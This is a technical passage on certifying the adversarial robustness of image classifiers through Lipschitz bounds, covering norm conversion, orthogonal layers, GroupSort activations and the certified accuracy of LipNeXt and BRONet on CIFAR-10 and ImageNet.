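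The all-patterns constant can be much easier to approximate. Wang and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it in the ℓ∞ norm to within a factor of 1.783. The constant ignores the biases, which in Jordan and Dimakis's network prevent neighbouring units from being on at the same time.

### Converting between norms

The bound also becomes looser when we compute a Lipschitz constant in one norm and use it for a certificate in another. To convert an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞, as we did earlier for the four-layer MNIST network, we divide it by √d, where d is the number of input values. √d is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. Equivalently, we can multiply the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by √d, as Jordan and Dimakis did for the last three methods in the table.

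The loss from this conversion depends on the gradient. If each of its 784 entries is 0.01, its ℓ1 norm is 7.84 and its Euclidean norm is 0.28. Multiplying the Euclidean norm by 28 gives 7.84, so the conversion loses nothing. If only one entry is nonzero, the two norms are equal and the conversion loses the full factor of 28. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the loss is only a factor of about 1.25. The MNIST results also suggest a small loss, because the norm product was 3.13 times the exact constant even after the conversion.

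The attacks on Weng and colleagues' six networks allow a similar check for distances. Dividing the ℓ2 distortion by √d gives about half the ℓ∞ distortion on MNIST and 73% to 81% of it on CIFAR-10. If the attacks came equally close to the true minimum in both norms, an exact ℓ2 certificate converted to ℓ∞ would be too small by a factor of about 2 on MNIST and 1.2 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' objection that converted bounds are too loose to be useful therefore seems too broad.

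Their objection is stronger for conversions in the opposite direction. An ℓ∞ certificate is also a valid ℓ2 certificate, because the Euclidean length of a change is never smaller than its largest entry. But on the four-layer MNIST network, the attack distortions were 0.13 in ℓ∞ and 1.89 in ℓ2, so even an exact ℓ∞ certificate would be about 15 times too small as an ℓ2 certificate.

An unnecessary factor can also make a method look worse than it is. Jordan and Dimakis multiplied ℓ2 constants by √d for the ℓ1 norm too, where the factor is not needed because the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its Euclidean length. They reported LipSDP's ℓ1 constant as about 162 times the exact one for an MNIST network in balls of radius 0.1. Without the factor of √d = 28, it is about 5.8 times the exact one.

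### Bounding the margin instead of its slope

Fast-Lin and similar methods bound the margin directly over the ball instead of converting a slope into a distance, so a steep stretch affects the result only to the extent that it lowers the margin. For g₁, Fast-Lin gives the exact distance of 5.05. For g = 1 − x₁ + 10|x₂|, it replaces ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) with the lower lines 0.5x₂ and −0.5x₂, which cancel. This leaves 1 − x₁, so Fast-Lin certifies the true distance of 1, while the exact Lipschitz constant certifies 0.1.

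Fast-Lin does badly on g₂, where it certifies only 0.12, because both ReLUs are undecided and its lines fit them poorly. Splitting the first ReLU into two cases solves the problem. If x is negative, the margin is always 1. If x is positive, the first unit's output is exactly x, and CROWN's lower line for the second unit is x − 0.05. The margin is then at least

1 − 10x + 9.9(x − 0.05) = 0.505 − 0.1x,

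which stays positive until x = 5.05. Splitting can't improve the Lipschitz bound in this way, because the slope of 10 really does occur next to the input.

Jordan and Dimakis note that exact robustness solvers based on mixed-integer programs need only the network's forward pass. LipMIP encodes both the forward and the backward pass, so using it to certify a single image means solving a more complicated problem than finding the true minimum distortion directly. But one constant from LipMIP can support robustness claims about a whole region of inputs, and researchers can test faster estimates against its exact value.

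For trained networks, we can only roughly estimate how much looseness would remain with an exact constant. On Weng and colleagues' three-layer toy MNIST network, the exact ℓ∞ distortion was 4.8 times the Fast-Lip bound. On Jordan and Dimakis's similarly sized MNIST networks, Fast-Lip's constant was 1.63 times the exact one. If the same ratio held for the toy network, an exact constant would reduce the looseness factor from 4.8 to about 3. Fast-Lin achieved roughly the same factor on that network without computing a Lipschitz constant. The true figure could be quite different, because the two sets of networks had different numbers of classes and Jordan and Dimakis centred their balls on random points instead of images.

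## Networks trained so that the norm product is tight

The large gaps so far all come from networks trained without regard to the norm product. The operator-norm bound can certify useful distances when training optimises it. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the bound certified an average ℓ2 distance of only 0.00029 for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. For a 2026 network trained to optimise the bound, it certifies a distance of 0.42 for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

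### Ordinary and adversarial training

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the product small. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay. The product of the layers' ℓ2 norms kept growing even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, probably because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, and larger weights widen that gap in scores.

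This growth doesn't necessarily weaken the certificates, because the margins grow too. When Bartlett and colleagues divided the norm product by the margin, the result fell during training. They also tried several strengths of weight decay, but the margins, divided by the norm product and a correction factor, did not clearly improve. This is some evidence that weight decay isn't why the operator-norm bound was tighter on some of Weng and colleagues' deeper networks.

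Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input, but mainly near the data. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain this by comparing an iterative attack with the power method. Each step of the attack multiplies the perturbation by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, which turns it towards the direction that the network stretches most. Training against the attack therefore penalises the Jacobian's operator norm at the training images. They proved that adversarial training is equivalent to operator-norm regularisation if the perturbations are too small to switch any ReLU, the attack's loss is the size of the change in the scores, and its step size tends to infinity.

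Roth and colleagues then computed the Jacobian's singular values at 200 CIFAR-10 test images for seven-layer convolutional networks. Adversarial training made the singular values much smaller. It also made the ReLUs less likely to switch on or off when the researchers added noise to test images, but not when they added it to random inputs. The norm product bounds the slope at every input, so an adversarially trained network can be flat around test images and still have a large product.

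In the same experiment, a penalty on each layer's operator norm had almost no effect on the Jacobian and improved robustness only slightly, possibly because the networks used batch normalisation, whose rescaling can undo a reduction in the weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues criticise earlier norm penalties, including this one, for ignoring batch normalisation. Roth and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength to match the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images, which may have kept the penalty weak.

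### Putting the certificate into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which rewards the network for a large certified distance. At each training step, the method estimates an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant and adds √2cL to the score of every class except the correct one, where c is the distance to certify. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin is larger than √2cL, which is the condition for the bound to certify a distance of c. If L is 6 and c is 0.5, for example, the correct class has to lead by more than 4.24.

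If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which no attack can fool but which is useless as a classifier.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured where an ordinary network loses its certified distance. For a convolutional network trained without regularisation, they obtained three ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Norm product ÷ steepest slope found anywhere | 39.9 |
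| Steepest slope found anywhere ÷ steepest slope found near the image | 1.13 |
| Attack distortion ÷ (margin ÷ steepest slope found near the image) | 1.82 |

These ratios multiply to a total looseness factor of about 82. If the norm product equaled the steepest slope, only a factor of about 2 would remain. The slopes come from searches that may have missed steeper points, so the first ratio may be too high and the last too low. Even so, the norm product is the obvious part to improve, and training can bring it closer to the steepest slope.

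*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes a similar method called GloRo (globally robust networks), which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2εL, where ε is the distance to certify. If the extra class has the highest score, the prediction is not certified at that distance. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, then increases the number of training images that are both correctly classified and certified.

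Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference that the training can make with a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at this image, but the margin drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a known, small Lipschitz constant has a certified distance of about 0.24 at the same image, more than three times the distance that fools the ResNet.

### Orthogonal layers

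A more direct approach gives every layer a norm of 1, so that the product of the norms is always 1. But this alone doesn't make the bound tight. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.01, and the next multiplies them by 0.01 and 1. Each layer has norm 1, but together they shrink every change by a factor of 100.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss from misalignment. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is 1, which equals the product of their norms.

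Most networks also need layers whose input and output sizes differ. Luo and colleagues note that a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy WWᵀ = I, but it maps some input changes to zero. The margin's gradient still keeps its length when backpropagation multiplies it by Wᵀ. A matrix with more outputs than inputs can satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve the length of every input change, but multiplying the gradient by Wᵀ may shorten it.

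Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train orthogonal weight matrices. The simplest adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, which usually makes the weights only nearly orthogonal.

Another method computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and t and −t elsewhere, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. Gradient descent can change t freely while the layer remains a rotation.

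The remaining method changes the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small update. Because the update is small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. The errors still accumulate, so *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

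Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues state that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so all it can do is shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. This holds when the image wraps around at its edges and is at least about twice as wide as the filter. (On a three-pixel row, the weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserve distances.)

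The LipNeXt network therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Why the ReLU fits badly

Orthogonal weights preserve the gradient's length, but a ReLU that is off sets its entry of the gradient to zero. If half the units in a layer are off, a gradient pointing in a random direction loses about half of its squared length. Ten such layers shrink it to about 1/32 of its original length. The certificate is still computed for a slope of 1, so it can be far too small. Keeping every unit on would avoid the loss but make the network linear.

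The absolute value is the simplest function that shows the problem. Huster and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it is hard to represent under a norm constraint. If a ReLU network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1.

No other network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute |x| with a smaller norm product. Let wᵢ and aᵢ be the input and output weights of unit i. For large positive x, only units with positive input weights (and perhaps some constant ones) are active, so their products aᵢwᵢ must add up to 1, the slope of |x| there. For large negative x, the slope is −1, so the products for the units with negative input weights must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖a‖‖w‖ is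 at least 2. If neither norm may exceed 1, the network can produce ½|x| but not |x|.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a different activation in 2019. GroupSort divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values within each group. It only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, the network can compute the absolute value in three steps:

(x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|.

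The first arrow is the sorting step, and the second is multiplication by the row (1, −1)/√2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the norm product equals the true Lipschitz constant.

Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately carry over to ℓ2. They also note that results of this kind cover only functions with a single output, while a classifier has one output per class.

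LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Both this activation and sorting in pairs preserve the gradient's length, and the choice between them made little difference on CIFAR-10, where 73.2% of the test images were certified at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 with the absolute value and 72.7% with sorting.

The ReLU can also work well if the network has a suitable structure. For example, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the usual rule for residual blocks gives a bound of 3. Some constrained networks use a matrix version of this block, x − 2WᵀReLU(Wx + b)/‖W‖₂², and the whole block has a constant of at most 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function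 with that constant. The difficulty therefore comes from combining ReLUs with a separate norm limit on every layer.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the bound guarantees that no perturbation smaller than a stated distance changes the classification. Clean accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly without an attack. The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. All distances are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

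| Dataset | Network | Distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
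| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, and BRONet on ImageNet, were trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without generated images, and at 36/255 it leads BRONet there by half a percentage point. Its lead is 3.6 points when BRONet is also trained without them. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, while BRONet has 86 million.

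These distances are useful but small. A change of size 36/255 can move one colour value by 36 steps, but spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each value by less than one step. An evenly spread change of size 108/255 moves each value by about two steps.

Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, but for any network it must lie between the certified and clean accuracies. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, these are 81.7% (at 36/255) and 92.7%. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 network without certificates, but they do not state the norm or size of the attack, so this figure can't be compared with LipNeXt's range.

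*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz-constrained networks and randomised smoothing as the leading methods for certified ℓ2 robustness. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. After a suitable transformation, the resulting score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This constant doesn't depend on the weights, so there are no layer norms to multiply. But the certificate holds only with high probability, and Hu and colleagues note that computing it takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image.

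A tight bound also leaves little room for numerical error. If each of 32 layers has a norm of 1.01 instead of the assumed 1, the product of the norms is 1.37, and the claimed distance can be 37% too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit in which Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes the certificate depend on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

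### What explains the remaining gap

For a given network, a better bound can raise certified accuracy no higher than clean accuracy. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, that would add at most 11 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 and 37 points at 108/255. If the current bound is close to exact, some of the uncertified images must have an adversarial example within the radius. An attack on the same network could show how many do.

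The bound may not be exact even if every layer preserves the gradient's length. Consider the margin g = 1 − ||x| − 0.5|, which a network can build from absolute values with every norm equal to 1. At x = 0 the margin is 0.5, so the bound certifies a distance of 0.5. But moving in either direction first raises the margin to 1, and it reaches zero only at a distance of 1.5. A tighter Lipschitz constant could not close this gap, because the slope already has size 1 everywhere except at the kinks. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate is exact close to the decision boundary if the margin between two classes is smooth and its gradient has length 1 around the boundary.

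Certified accuracy also depends on the architecture. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a fixed depth of 32 layers, clean accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a distance of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, with almost no gain beyond 32 layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

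Adding training data can improve the certificates without changing the bound or the architecture. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255, while its clean accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. Brau and colleagues cite a study by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

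Training for a larger certified distance can also lower clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate two-billion-parameter networks for the two ImageNet distances, and clean accuracy was 41.0% for the larger distance and 57.0% for the smaller. Training against a loose bound could cause this loss, because it may force the network to be flatter than its true robustness requires. A loose certificate can't cause it at evaluation, because clean accuracy is measured without one.
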